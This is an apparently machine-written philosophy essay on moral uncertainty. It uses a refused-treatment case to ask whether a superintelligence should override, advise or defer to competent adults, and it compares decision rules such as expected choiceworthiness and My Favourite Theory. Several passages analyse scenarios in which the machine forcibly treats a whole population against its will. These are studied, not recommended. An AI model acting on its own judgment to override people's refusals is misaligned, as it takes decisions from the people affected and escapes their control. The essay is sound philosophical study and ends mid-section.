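# Moral uncertainty and whether a superintelligence should override human choices

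## The decision and the tools for stating it

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which moral theory is true, rather than about the facts. Catholic theologians argued in the seventeenth century over how to act under it. Jansenists held that one ought to avoid any action with even a small probability of being wrong, whereas Jesuits might allow an action if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. Philosophers returned to the problem late in the twentieth century, with a particular interest in abortion. It has received sustained attention since Ted Lockhart's 2000 book *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*.

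A superintelligence, a machine far more capable than people at almost any intellectual task, could face the same problem. Its builders might succeed in making it benevolent and still be unable to tell it which theory of benevolence is true. The theories disagree about when a benevolent agent may override people, or act against their choices for their own good or the good of others. They also disagree about when it should defer, or let a choice stand even though it judges the choice mistaken.

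### The refused treatment case

Suppose that a population of competent adults refuses a medical treatment. The treatment is safe and would do them good, and a superintelligence has the means to give it to them anyway. It has three options:

- Override: treat them in spite of the refusal.
- Advise: inform them, urge them to accept and make acceptance easy, but leave the decision with them.
- Defer: leave the refusal alone.

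The people who refuse the treatment are the ones it would benefit, so nobody can defend Override here as protection for third parties. Under a rule that goes back to John Stuart Mill, preventing harm to others is the only justification for using power over a person against his will. *Can identity-relative paternalism shift the focus from the principle of autonomy?* (2023), an article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, describes this rule as "almost axiomatic" in bioethics. According to the article, people who want to justify paternalism have typically either denied that autonomy always outweighs other ethical principles, or accepted its importance but doubted that the particular decision was really autonomous.

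The second route mostly raises questions of fact, such as whether the people understood what they were refusing, whether someone pressured them, and whether they refused out of a passing fear. Doubt about these questions is empirical uncertainty, which more evidence can reduce. The case describes the people as competent, which settles these questions in advance. That leaves the first route, which evidence about the treatment or the patients does not settle. A machine could know how the illness would progress in every patient and how each would feel afterwards, and still not know how much their refusal ought to count.

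MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, give a political example with the same structure. The members of a government know exactly how a carbon tax would affect people alive now and people not yet born, but they do not know how to weigh one group's interests against the other's. The book mostly assumes certainty about the facts, for simplicity, as does the refused treatment case, but a real machine would be uncertain about both the facts and the moral question.

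### Three theories of benevolence

The welfare view is that benevolence means making people's lives go well, and that a life goes well to the extent that it is happy. A person's refusal then matters only as evidence of what is good for him. Makins (2023), in *Patients, doctors and risk attitudes*, calls this the evidential view of preferences. On this view, what a person wants can differ from what is good for him, but he is usually the best judge of what will make him better or worse off, so a doctor who cares only about well-being still has reason to follow his wishes. That reason does not apply in the refused treatment case, because the machine already knows that the treatment would leave these people happier.

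The preference view, which Makins calls the constitutive view, holds that a person's well-being consists in getting what he wants. On this view, treating people who do not want treatment is worse for them, however healthy they become. But Makins describes a patient who is always cautious about his health and wishes he were not, and argues that doctors should not defer to that caution. A refusal based on such caution would carry less weight on the preference view. The figures below assume that people stand by their refusal on reflection.

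On the rights view, people have a right to decide what happens to their own bodies, and a benevolent machine may help them only in ways that respect it. This view is easy to confuse with the preference view because in this case both imply that the machine should leave the refusal alone. Groll, in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, starts from the common thought that one respects a person's will about his own good by doing what he wills because he wills it, and argues that someone can do this and still fail to respect him. A machine that follows the preference view may show how. It does what people want because they want it, but it adds up their preferences and would treat them against their will if doing so satisfied more of those preferences overall. On the rights view, the refusal bears on who gets to decide, which is a separate question from how much good the decision does.

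The table gives each theory's assessment of the three options. All the figures are illustrative.

| Theory | Credence | Override | Advise | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare view | 0.45 | 20 | 14 | 0 |
| Preference view | 0.20 | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Rights view | 0.35 | 0 | 9k | 10k |

The credence is the probability the machine assigns to the theory. The other entries are degrees of choiceworthiness, or how strongly the theory favours an option once all its considerations are taken together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that utilities in decision theory need not measure good results. The same is true of choiceworthiness, so a theory of rights can have a row in the table alongside theories of welfare. Advise scores fairly well on every theory. Many people would accept the treatment if someone explained it and made it easy to get, which is why Advise scores 14 on the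 welfare view. Urging people to accept it slightly bothers those who want to be left alone, and on the rights view it puts a little pressure on a decision that is theirs to make.

The first two rows share a unit because both measure welfare, though they differ over what welfare consists in. This shared unit is an assumption. MacAskill and colleagues defend a similar one with the example of Abel, who is unsure whether pleasure, accomplishment, or both have value, but has no doubt about how the two would trade off if both did. They think he can reasonably apply that exchange rate to the theories on which only one of them has value. The table supposes that the machine has a similar belief about happiness and satisfied preferences. In another of their examples, Beth is certain that pleasure and accomplishment would be incomparable even if both had value. A machine with her beliefs could not put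 the first two rows on one scale.

The rights view does not measure welfare, so its row must be converted into welfare units. The exchange rate k is the number of welfare units equal to one unit on the rights view.

### Maximizing expected choiceworthiness

The best-known rule for combining such assessments is maximizing expected choiceworthiness, or MEC. The agent multiplies an option's choiceworthiness on each theory by the credence in that theory, adds up the products, and chooses the option with the highest total. In the notation that MacAskill (2014), in *Normative Uncertainty*, uses, with C for credence, CW for choiceworthiness and T₁ to Tₙ for the theories, the expected choiceworthiness of an option A is

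EC(A) = C(T₁) × CW₁(A) + C(T₂) × CW₂(A) + … + C(Tₙ) × CWₙ(A)

Leave Advise aside for the moment and take the two options that are furthest apart:

EC(Override) = 0.45 × 20 + 0.20 × 0 + 0.35 × 0 = 9

EC(Defer) = 0.45 × 0 + 0.20 × 10 + 0.35 × 10k = 2 + 3.5k

Defer's total therefore exceeds Override's by 3.5k − 7, so Defer wins only if k is greater than 2. When k is 1, Override totals 9 and Defer totals 5.5, so the machine treats everyone. When k is 3, Defer's total rises to 12.5, so the machine leaves them alone. The facts and the credences are the same in both cases.

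At the threshold of k = 2, overriding the refusal is worse than deferring by 20 welfare units on the rights view, which equals the benefit of the treatment on the welfare view. The two options tie, even though the rights view has the lower credence, because the preference view adds 2 to the total for Defer. If the preference view were neutral between the two options, k would have to exceed about 2.6 for Defer to have the higher total.

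### Why a common scale is necessary, and why some theories give only a ranking

The rights view by itself does not determine the value of k. Its row could be 0, 9, 10 or 0, 900, 1,000. Both versions rank the options in the same order and make the gap between Override and Advise nine times the gap between Advise and Defer, so a machine certain of the rights view would make the same choices with either. But when the row is summed with the other two, Override has a higher total than Defer with the smaller numbers and a lower total with the larger ones.

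By contrast, adding a constant to a row does not change the order of the options. If every entry on the welfare view went up by 50, every option's total would go up by 22.5. So MEC requires an intertheoretic comparison, a claim about how large a difference in value on one theory is relative to a difference on another. It does not require anyone to know how good an option is in absolute terms on each theory.

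Such comparisons can be hard to make. MacAskill and colleagues consider a theory of rights, on which it is wrong to kill one person to save fifty, and utilitarianism, on which it is wrong not to. They ask whether more is at stake according to the first theory or the second, and find no intuitive answer. Comparing the wrong of overriding someone's refusal with the loss of a health benefit seems to raise the same kind of question.

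Before anyone can compare differences between theories, the differences within each theory must have a size. One way to measure them is by how the theory ranks gambles. On the welfare view, Advise's score of 14 means that it is exactly as choiceworthy as a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of Override and a 30 per cent chance of Defer, because 0.7 × 20 is 14. On the rights view, its score of 9k means that it is as choiceworthy as a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of Defer and a 10 per cent chance of Override.

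A strict believer in rights may reject that last sentence. He may say that if imposing treatment on a competent adult is absolutely forbidden, no chance of doing so is acceptable for the sake of sparing people unwelcome advice, whether the chance is one in ten or one in a billion. Then no probability makes the gamble and Advise equally good, which violates the continuity assumption of expected utility theory. His theory ranks Defer first, Advise second and Override last, but it doesn't define how far apart they are.

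MacAskill and colleagues consider Kant's ethics a plausible example of a theory that only ranks options. It ranks murder as less choiceworthy than lying, and lying as less choiceworthy than failing to help someone in need, but they think it makes no sense to ask whether the gap between murder and lying is larger than the gap between lying and failing to help. An agent with any credence in such a theory cannot maximize expected choiceworthiness (MEC) across all the theories it takes seriously. For these cases, MacAskill and colleagues use voting rules, which can work with rankings alone.

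Many theories of rights, however, allow an agent to breach a constraint when enough good depends on it, as MacAskill and Ord (2018) point out in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* If a theory permits killing one person to save ten thousand but not to save fewer, that threshold shows how wrong the killing is on that theory. The rights view in the table is moderate in this way. The ratios between its entries are definite, and only the conversion into welfare units is missing.

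### The argument from empirical uncertainty

The main argument for averaging over moral theories is that people already average over possible outcomes, or ought to, when they are unsure of the facts. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under uncertainty, an agent should multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and choose the option with the highest sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a case due to Frank Jackson. A doctor has three drugs for a patient's skin complaint. Drug A will partly relieve the complaint. One of B and C will cure it and the other will kill the patient, but the doctor cannot tell which is which. If a cure is worth 100, partial relief 90 and death −100, then B and C each have an expected utility of 0 and A has 90. The doctor ought to prescribe A, even though it is certain not to be the best drug.

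MacAskill and Ord give a moral counterpart. Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients: Anne, who is human, and Charlotte, who is a chimpanzee. The whole vial would bring Anne to a welfare level of 50 or Charlotte to 100, and half each would bring both to 49. Susan knows all this, but she gives equal credence to the view that a chimpanzee's welfare has no value and the view that it has the same value as a human's. On the first view, giving Anne the whole vial is worth 50, splitting it is worth 49, and giving Charlotte the whole vial is worth 0. On the second, the values are 50, 98 and 100. The averages are 50, 73.5 and 50, so MEC favours splitting the drug.

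Splitting the vial is second best whichever view is true, but giving all of it to either patient looks reckless. Choosing to split it is hedging, which means choosing an option because it does tolerably well by several theories, even if the most likely theory ranks another option first. In the refused treatment case, Advise comes second on every theory.

Cases like Susan's make it plausible that an agent should take both credences and stakes into account. MacAskill and Ord then argue more directly that an agent should use the same rule for moral uncertainty as for empirical uncertainty. They observe that the things people are unsure about can be sorted in many ways, such as into necessary and contingent truths, or into biological propositions and all others. None of these divisions changes which decision theory applies, so it would be arbitrary if the division between moral propositions and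 all others did.

A person can have a credence of 35 per cent that people have a right to refuse treatment, even if moral truths, if there are any, hold necessarily. Credence describes the person's confidence, so the claim itself doesn't need to have a chance of being true in the way a coin has a chance of landing heads. MacAskill and Ord illustrate this with a bet that pays $10 if the thousandth digit of π is a 7. That claim is also necessarily true or necessarily false, but a person who hasn't worked it out should still give it a credence of 0.1 and be willing to pay $1 for the bet.

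Their other example is about Sophie, who is deciding whether to eat chicken. She is certain that it would be wrong to eat any animal that is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She cannot tell whether her doubt is empirical, about what chickens can experience, or moral, about what it takes to be a person. If the two kinds of uncertainty called for different rules, Sophie might have to find out which kind she has before deciding whether to eat the chicken, and doing so might be worth a good deal of effort. MacAskill and Ord think this absurd. A machine could easily be in her position, unsure whether a refusal made in fear was autonomous and unable to tell whether its uncertainty is about fear or about autonomy.

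In Sophie's case, however, the stakes are the same wherever her doubt comes from, since eating a person would be equally wrong either way. The doctor with three drugs likewise has one patient and one scale of health. Choosing between the welfare view and the rights view is harder because the common scale those examples assume is in dispute. The analogy therefore supports averaging only if the machine is given a value for k. MacAskill and Ord likewise defend MEC only where theories give comparable magnitudes, and they admit that no existing account of such comparisons seems completely plausible to them.

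They are also less committed to averaging than the name of the rule suggests. If a rational agent should give extra weight to bad possibilities when unsure of the facts, they would want the same adjustment under moral uncertainty. MEC also inherits the defects of expected utility theory. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, notes that one of these is fanaticism, in which a theory with tiny credence determines a decision because the stakes would be enormous if it were true.

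### The positions that follow

According to MacAskill's *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty* (2019), several philosophers have claimed that taking moral uncertainty into account yields robust lessons for some practical questions, despite widespread moral disagreement. It is an open question whether overriding people's choices is one of them, and there are four main positions on it.

The first is that the machine should not hedge. It might follow the theory it thinks most likely, a rule known as My Favourite Theory. Here the most likely theory is the welfare view, so the machine would choose Override, even though the other two theories have a combined credence of 0.55 and both rank Override last. People who think k has no true value have a reason to look for a rule of this kind, because it requires no comparisons.

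Those who accept hedging disagree about which option it favours. Some expect it to favour deference, because forcing treatment on a competent adult may be a grave wrong, while respecting a refusal at worst forgoes a benefit. In terms of the table, they think k is well above 2. Others expect it to favour intervention, because the benefit could be much larger than the table's illustrative 20 on the welfare view. If the treatment prevented early death on a large scale, that figure would be far higher, and k would also have to be far higher for Defer to match the alternative. What could determine k is also disputed.

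The last position is to seek a compromise between the theories instead of a weighted sum. One proposal is a moral parliament, in which each theory gets imagined delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates negotiate and vote on what to do. For instance, delegates for the welfare view and the rights view could settle on Advise without agreeing how many units of welfare a right is worth.

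## The view that a machine should follow one theory and not hedge

Gustafsson (2022) observes in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that many people who are unsure about ethics call themselves Kantians, libertarians or utilitarians and try to live by the theory they like best, rather than average over theories. The rule behind this habit is My Favourite Theory, under which an option is acceptable if the theory with the highest credence permits it. Edward Gracely proposed the rule in 1996, in one of the earliest modern papers on moral uncertainty. Under a closely related rule, My Favourite Option, an agent adds up the credences of the theories that permit each option and chooses the option most likely to be permissible.

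If a theory permits only the option it ranks highest, the two rules give opposite verdicts on the refused treatment. My Favourite Theory leads to Override, because the welfare view is the most likely single view. My Favourite Option leads to Defer, because the other two views rank it first and have a combined credence of 0.55. Neither rule leads to Advise, because no theory in the table ranks it first.

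### The attraction of avoiding comparisons

Neither rule requires a value for k, whereas MEC's verdict depends on it. Gustafsson thinks exchange rates like k seem arbitrary, because moral theories typically don't include a way to compare their evaluations with those of other theories.

Gustafsson's example is the choice between total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, and average utilitarianism, which ranks them by the mean. In a population of eight billion, giving one person an extra unit of well-being raises the total by one and the average by one eight-billionth. If a unit of average well-being counts the same as a unit of total well-being, average utilitarianism will have almost no influence on most choices. Any other exchange rate between the two seems arbitrary too. Gustafsson adds that there has to be a reason for choosing one rate over another,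 but that this doesn't require a master scale, just as two currencies can have an exchange rate without a world currency.

Following one theory also gives some protection against fanaticism. Under My Favourite Theory, a theory with tiny credence has no influence unless every theory with higher credence is indifferent between the options. Under My Favourite Option, it can change the choice only when the leading options are nearly tied.

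My Favourite Option is open to value pumps, in which an agent pays for a series of swaps and ends up with what it had at the start. Suppose that three theories have equal credence and rank three options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three theories favour A over B, two favour B over C, and two favour C over A. An agent who follows My Favourite Option and faces one swap at a time would give up B for A, then A for C, then C for B. If it paid a small fee for each swap, it would have B again but less money. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended My Favourite Theory in 2014, counted as an advantage that it avoids value pumps, unless the favourite theory is itself open to them.

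### The problem of counting theories

In its simplest form, My Favourite Theory allows pointless risks. Suppose the favourite theory permits two options and a less likely theory forbids one of them. The agent would lose nothing by avoiding the forbidden option, but the rule still allows it. Gustafsson and Torpman's version fixes this by using the second most credible theory to break the tie, then the third, and so on.

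Gustafsson and Torpman's version also covers ties in credence. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a man evenly divided between a pro-choice view and a radical pro-life view. Under the simple rule, he could try to sabotage an abortion clinic on Wednesday, following the pro-life view, and punish himself for it on Thursday, following the pro-choice view. Gustafsson and Torpman rule this out by forbidding him to switch to the view he has most recently violated.

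Deciding what counts as one theory is harder. Suppose the machine notices that its welfare view is really two views, one that defines happiness as how pleasant each moment feels and another that defines it as how satisfied people are with their lives. Both favour Override. If the machine divides its credence of 0.45 into 0.25 and 0.20, the rights view, at 0.35, becomes the most probable, and the machine switches to Defer. It does so even though it has learned nothing new about the treatment or about rights and is as confident as before that happiness is what matters. Similarly, someone who gave ten versions of utilitarianism a credence of 9 per cent each and egoism the remaining 10 per cent would have to follow egoism.

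Gustafsson and Torpman proposed that two theories count as versions of the same theory only if the agent is certain never to face a situation in which they prescribe different actions. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this test splits almost every theory into many, so even the favourite has very little credence. They describe Tracy, who is 98 per cent confident in prioritarianism, the view that benefits to the worse off matter more. She is unsure how much more, so her credence is spread over 98 versions at 1 per cent each. She gives the remaining 2 per cent to utilitarianism, which makes it her favourite theory. She must therefore choose the unequal distribution in the case before her, although all 98 versions of prioritarianism favour the equal one. This problem would probably be worse for a superintelligence, which could expect to face so many kinds of decision that it could seldom be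 certain two versions would never prescribe different actions.

Gustafsson replies that the objection relies either on My Favourite Option, which is open to value pumps, or on the intuition that the versions of prioritarianism belong together. If they do belong together, there must be some non-arbitrary way of grouping theories, and My Favourite Theory can use it. So the rule could be repaired, but someone still has to supply the grouping. Grouping theories by what they prescribe in the decision at hand doesn't work, because it turns My Favourite Theory into My Favourite Option.

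Another suggestion, which Gustafsson took from Christian Tarsney, is to group theories whose values are comparable. The agent finds the group with the highest total credence and maximizes expected choiceworthiness within it. In the refused treatment case, the welfare view and the preference view share a unit, so they form a group with a credence of 0.65. Override totals 9, Advise 7.9 and Defer 2. The machine chooses Override again, and the rights view has no effect on the result. MacAskill and colleagues point out that the problem returns if the theories are not comparable with one another. Each of Tracy's 99 theories would then form its own group, and she would again follow utilitarianism.

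My Favourite Option avoids the counting problem because Override has a 0.45 chance of being right and Defer a 0.55 chance, however finely the machine divides the welfare view.

### Blindness to stakes

Both rules ignore how much is at stake. If overriding the refusal were a thousand times worse on the rights view than the table supposes, My Favourite Theory would still lead to Override. If the treatment saved millions of lives, My Favourite Option would still lead to Defer, as long as the credences and rankings stayed the same. MacAskill and colleagues also object that both rules exclude compromises. In the case of Susan, who has one vial and two dying patients, splitting the drug is slightly wrong on both views she takes seriously. The rules therefore allow her to give the whole vial to either patient but not to split it, and they rule out Advise for the same reason.

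Defenders of My Favourite Theory reply that one theory can have more at stake than another only if their values can be compared, which these defenders deny. In a case that Gustafsson discusses, an agent has slightly more credence in one theory than in another, say 0.51 and 0.49. The first theory gives one option a value of 5 and the alternative 4, while the second gives them 1 and 4. The expected values are 3.04 and 4, so the agent seems to have good reason to choose the alternative. But the first theory's values, like the rights view's row in the table, can be scaled up. If they are multiplied by ten, the first option has the higher expected value, 25.99 to 22.36, so neither theory has more at stake unless something fixes the scale.

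This reply works only where theories cannot be compared. Susan's two views both measure welfare and differ only over whether a chimpanzee's welfare counts, so it is natural to use the same unit for both. The reply is more convincing when the choice is between the welfare view and the rights view. Even there, Gustafsson no longer defends My Favourite Theory, because he has since found an argument against it, and against My Favourite Option, that does not depend on comparing theories.

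### Denying that moral uncertainty matters

Some philosophers reject hedging on the more radical ground that an agent's uncertainty about morality usually makes no difference to what it ought to do. In *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, Harman (2015) calls her version of this view Actualism. According to Actualism, how a person should act usually depends on her beliefs about the non-moral facts and on which moral theory is actually true. In the refused treatment case, the machine knows that competent people are refusing something that would benefit them. Whatever the value of k, the machine ought to treat them if the welfare view is true and leave them alone if the rights view is true, even if it has little credence in the rights view.

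Harman's main argument is about blame. Anne gives her dying husband what she has every reason to think is a cure, but it is poison. Given her beliefs, she did what she should have done. Harman holds that a person is to blame for an act only if, given her beliefs, she should not have done it, so Anne is not to blame. If a person's moral credences determine how he should act, then someone who is certain of a false moral view should do what that view requires, and he isn't to blame either.

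But Harman thinks that such people are often to blame. In Harman's example, Max works for a Mafia family and sincerely believes that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people when the family's financial interests are in danger. Harman thinks this belief doesn't excuse him, and concludes that moral credences do not determine how a person should act.

Anne and Max both act on false beliefs, but Anne doesn't know that she is poisoning anyone, whereas Max knows that he is killing innocent people. Harman thinks blame depends on whether a person cares enough about facts like these. She rejects the possible objection that Max is to blame only for forming his moral beliefs carelessly, because it understates his guilt and he may not have been careless. Ethics is hard, and people who think about it seriously and listen to the arguments can still end up with terrible views.

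In another of Harman's cases, Bob has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive, as he taught her twin brother. He is 90 per cent sure that he ought to keep the promise, but after listening to some conservative speeches he has a 10 per cent credence that teaching a woman to drive is gravely wrong. If the wrong is grave enough on that view, hedging would mean breaking his promise. Harman thinks he should teach Sue, who could reasonably resent him if he refused. A machine with some credence in the view that women may not refuse treatment would be in a similar position.

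Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, reaches a similar conclusion. If moral uncertainty mattered, a person could act wrongly by being morally reckless, just as a doctor acts wrongly by gambling with a dangerous drug. Weatherson says that "there is no wrong of moral recklessness". He argues that trying to avoid it would involve an unpleasant motive, which Michael Smith calls moral fetishism. People with this motive would care about doing the right thing as such, rather than about helping the needy or keeping their promises.

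Weatherson also draws an analogy with prudence. A man can stop at an art gallery on his way home without giving anything up. He knows that the art is beautiful but that he won't enjoy it. He thinks appreciating beauty might make his life go better, but probably wouldn't. Weatherson thinks the man isn't making a mistake if he goes straight home. If uncertainty about what is good for oneself doesn't call for hedging, perhaps moral uncertainty doesn't either.

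### Replies to Harman and Weatherson

MacAskill and colleagues answer that a good person can care both about doing right and about the things that make acts right. A machine might care about both people's happiness and their right to refuse, and weigh them against each other because it is unsure which matters more. They also note that Weatherson allows a person to avoid an act because, for instance, it might be cowardly, which already lets some moral uncertainty affect what a person should do.

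They find the gallery example misleading because it is hard to imagine the man giving up nothing by visiting, when he could spend the time on something he enjoys. They suggest replacing it with a choice between two routes home that are equally long and tiring, one of which passes great works of architecture. If there is some chance that seeing the buildings would be good for him, it seems sensible to take that route, even though he won't enjoy them.

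Bob's case is more troubling for defenders of hedging. They could reply that an agent should hedge using the credences he ought to have, and that Bob ought not to give the conservative view 10 per cent. MacAskill and colleagues leave open whether to use actual or justified credences. They also point out that even if a conscientious person would never be moved by obviously unreasonable views, he could still be unsure how to weigh reasonable values such as kindness and honesty. The three views in the refused treatment case all seem reasonable, so an agent who excluded unreasonable views would still have to decide between them.

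MacAskill and colleagues agree that certainty alone is no excuse, and say that Hitler would be to blame even if he was certain he was right. They would excuse Susan because she took in all the evidence, did her best to work out what was right, and chose a minor wrong to avoid risking a major one. They think an agent who has done her best to identify what makes acts wrong has done all one can expect of her. This does not fully answer Harman, since Max may also have done his best, and it is hard to accept that one could expect nothing more of him.

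A better reply separates what is right from what is reasonable for an uncertain agent. Susan knows that splitting the drug is wrong on both of her views, yet it seems that she ought to split it. If "ought" meant the same thing throughout, this conclusion would contradict both views, and she would have to give them up. She doesn't have to, because her conclusion is about what is reasonable given her uncertainty. Claire Field also appeals to cases with this structure in *Recklessness and Uncertainty*, where she argues that the apparent asymmetries between moral and factual uncertainty can be explained away.

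Once the two senses are separate, Harman can no longer infer that Max is blameless from the claim that killing is reasonable given his beliefs. Someone with evil aims can pursue them rationally and still be to blame, and the same may be true of Max. Harman would object that defenders of hedging are making a moral claim, since they would give the same advice to someone who cared nothing for morality. MacAskill and colleagues can accept this. On their account, the advice describes what a rational and morally conscientious person with the same credences would do, and someone who doesn't care about morality falls short of that standard.

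Actualism is also hard to put into practice. MacAskill and Ord argue that telling Susan to do what is right given the non-moral facts is no use to her, because she doesn't know which moral view is true. The builders of a superintelligence would have the same difficulty. Even if they accepted everything Harman says about blame, they would still have to give the machine some way of deciding. If they built in the theory they believed to be true, the machine would in effect be following their favourite theory.

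### The regress problem

An agent that is unsure about morality may also be unsure how to handle that uncertainty. The machine might have some credence in My Favourite Theory, which leads to Override, some in My Favourite Option, which leads to Defer, and some in MEC, whose verdict depends on k. It would then need a rule for choosing among these rules, and it might be unsure about that rule too. Weatherson and Harman both raise this as an objection to theories of moral uncertainty.

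MacAskill and colleagues reply that even if doubt is possible at each level, it doesn't follow that anyone could have doubts at all levels at once. They add that humans have limited minds and soon lose track of what the higher levels mean. This second point is less reassuring about a superintelligence, which could presumably follow the levels much further up.

They also sketch a method for an agent whose doubts end at some level. An agent that is unsure about morality but not about the rule for moral uncertainty should follow that rule. If it is also unsure about the rule, it should move up a level, and keep going until it reaches a rule it doesn't doubt. They admit that this gives no answer to an agent that is uncertain at every level.

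MacAskill and colleagues' last reply is that every theory must at some point apply even to people who doubt it. Even the principle that people should deal with moral uncertainty however they see fit applies to those who reject it. An Actualist could then ask why the true moral theory shouldn't apply directly to people who doubt it. In response, MacAskill and colleagues can point to Susan, who needs some way to choose before she knows which theory is true. A machine's builders could end the regress by fixing a rule in its design, but they would need to be right about that rule.

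### What this means for deference

Whether a machine that doesn't hedge would defer to people or treat an entire population against its will depends on which rule it follows and on small differences in credence. If it moved 0.06 of its credence from the welfare view to the rights view, the welfare view would have 0.39 and the rights view 0.41, and My Favourite Theory would switch from Override to Defer. If it moved 0.06 the other way, the welfare view would have 0.51, and My Favourite Option would switch from Defer to Override.

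Under MEC, the same shifts would change the totals gradually, and the verdict could flip only when the totals were close. Under My Favourite Theory, the machine acts as though the welfare view were certain, even though it considers that view more likely false than true. If the welfare view is false, the two views that oppose Override still have no effect on this decision, or on any later one where the welfare view remains the machine's favourite. My Favourite Option at least takes account of how much credence the machine gives to theories that oppose an act, but not of how strongly those theories oppose it.

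An Actualist machine would do the right thing if its builders had chosen the true theory. If they had chosen the rights view and it was true, the machine would respect every refusal, however beneficial overriding it would be according to the welfare view. If they had wrongly chosen the welfare view, the machine would override people whenever doing so made them happier, with no moral uncertainty to restrain it.

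## The case that hedging favours leaving people to choose

When a machine hedges, the theories it rates less likely still affect what it does. The case for expecting them to favour deference is that many moral theories treat overriding a competent person's choice as wrong in itself, whatever the consequences, while few if any treat respecting such a choice that way. The welfare view does rank Defer last, but only because people then go without the treatment. If the treatment did nothing for them, the welfare view would give no reason against Defer.

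*Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* (van de Poel, 2025) lists nine principles that philosophers and risk analysts have proposed for deciding when one party may expose another to a risk. One requires informed and voluntary consent, another forbids infringing on the autonomy of the person who bears the risk, and a third forbids subjecting people to someone's arbitrary power. Others only compare total benefits with total harms. A person's refusal does not count in favour of imposing the risk under any of the nine.

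### The asymmetry argument

The argument from this difference has four steps:

1. On some theories in which the machine has credence, overriding a competent choice is wrong in itself.
2. On none of them is respecting a competent choice wrong in itself.
3. Under MEC, a theory affects the totals in proportion to its credence and to how strongly it favours one option over another.
4. So uncertainty about whether autonomy matters in itself lowers Override's total relative to Defer's, and nothing of the same kind lowers Defer's.

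In the refused treatment case, this weight is the 3.5k that the rights view adds to Defer's total, which favours Defer for any positive k. The preference view adds another 2, but not because it counts overriding people as a wrong in itself.

The asymmetry settles the matter only when nothing else is at stake. If the treatment had no effect on happiness, Defer would do at least as well as Override on every view, and even a small credence in the rights view would be enough to make the machine defer. But if the treatment makes people happier, uncertainty about the value of happiness favours Override, because many theories hold that happiness is good in itself and hardly any hold that it is bad in itself. Someone who argues for deference therefore has to show that the value of autonomy typically outweighs this.

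### Barrett and Schmidt on coercive laws

Barrett and Schmidt develop the argument furthest in *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification* (2024). They ask whether moral uncertainty supports public reason liberalism, a family of political theories on which a government may enforce a coercive law only if the law is publicly justified, meaning that the government can justify it to every reasonable person. The principle never requires a government to enforce a law, so any mistakes it leads to are on the side of leaving people alone.

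They treat public justification as a rule for governments that could be good even if breaking it would occasionally be better. They compare it to a ban on torture. Someone with some credence in utilitarianism might accept that torture would be best in certain emergencies and still want governments never to torture, because such emergencies are so rare and the risk of unjustified torture is so high.

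The simplest argument for the rule is that it avoids error. They find this argument in outline in the work of the political philosophers John Rawls and Gerald Gaus. Suppose that for every proposed law, at least one reasonable person correctly judges whether it is justified. Then a government that drops every law to which some reasonable person objects will never enforce an unjustified one.

Barrett and Schmidt think this argument fails. A government commits what they call a moral false positive when it enforces a law that is in fact unjustified, and a moral false negative when it fails to enforce a justified one. The rule reduces false positives but produces more false negatives, since one mistaken objector is enough to block a justified law. The simple argument gives no reason to mind one kind of error more than the other. It also ignores how bad each error would be, which is the fault they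 find in My Favourite Option. A machine that always deferred would have the same problem. It would never violate anyone's right to refuse treatment, but if the welfare view is true, it would leave a whole population worse off for nothing.

They therefore look for reasons to think that, when reasonable people reject a law, enforcing it is more likely to be a mistake than not enforcing it, or would be a more serious mistake. One of the four reasons they find is that reasonable objections are evidence. If people who have thought carefully about a law believe it is wrong, there is a significant probability that they are right. This makes false positives worth worrying about, but it doesn't show how severe they would be or that they are more likely than false negatives.

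Another reason to leave people to choose is that public reason liberals may be correct. They argue that enforcing a law over reasonable objections is disrespectful or authoritarian, that it damages social trust and political community, and that such laws are less stable and provoke more resistance. Public justification is valuable in itself according to some moral theories and irrelevant according to others, but no plausible theory implies that it is bad. Giving these arguments some credence raises the probability that enforcing a rejected law is wrong. It also makes failing to enforce such a law less serious, because even a law that a government ought to enforce loses some of its value if enforcing it shows disrespect.

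There may also be a presumption against coercion. On many theories, coercion is wrong unless something justifies it, and wrongful acts are worse than wrongful omissions. Other theories deny both claims, but no plausible theory reverses them by holding, for example, that failing to coerce someone is wrong in itself. This is the clearest case of the asymmetry argument. Barrett and Schmidt still doubt that the considerations so far establish the rule for anyone who doesn't already have high credence in the values behind them.

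They think a low bar for justification strengthens the case. On many versions of public reason liberalism, a law counts as justified to a person if he thinks it better than no law or could live with it, even if he thinks it far from ideal. Few laws fail this test, so the rule blocks few good ones. The laws that do fail are ones that some reasonable person considers terrible, so enforcing them carries a greater moral risk. The following example shows how two reasonable people might assess three possible laws on the same subject.

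| Judged by | No law | Law 1 | Law 2 | Law 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | Terrible | Acceptable | Excellent | Terrible |
| Second person | Terrible | Acceptable | Terrible | Excellent |

If a law had to be everyone's first choice, the government could enforce none, which both people would consider a disaster. If the bar is low, it may enforce Law 1. MEC would probably also favour Law 1 for someone who divided his credence equally between the two people's moral views, even though he could be certain that Law 1 was not the best option. In the refused treatment case, Advise corresponds to Law 1. Its expected choiceworthiness is 11.05 when k is 1 and 17.35 when k is 3, higher than that of Override or Defer for both values of k.

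### Animals, future people and the limits of the rule

The remaining danger is that the rule might block a law needed to prevent something terrible. We might hope this would be rare, since a real disaster is usually bad for many reasons and from every reasonable point of view. No reasonable person, for example, rejects the laws that prevent widespread killing.

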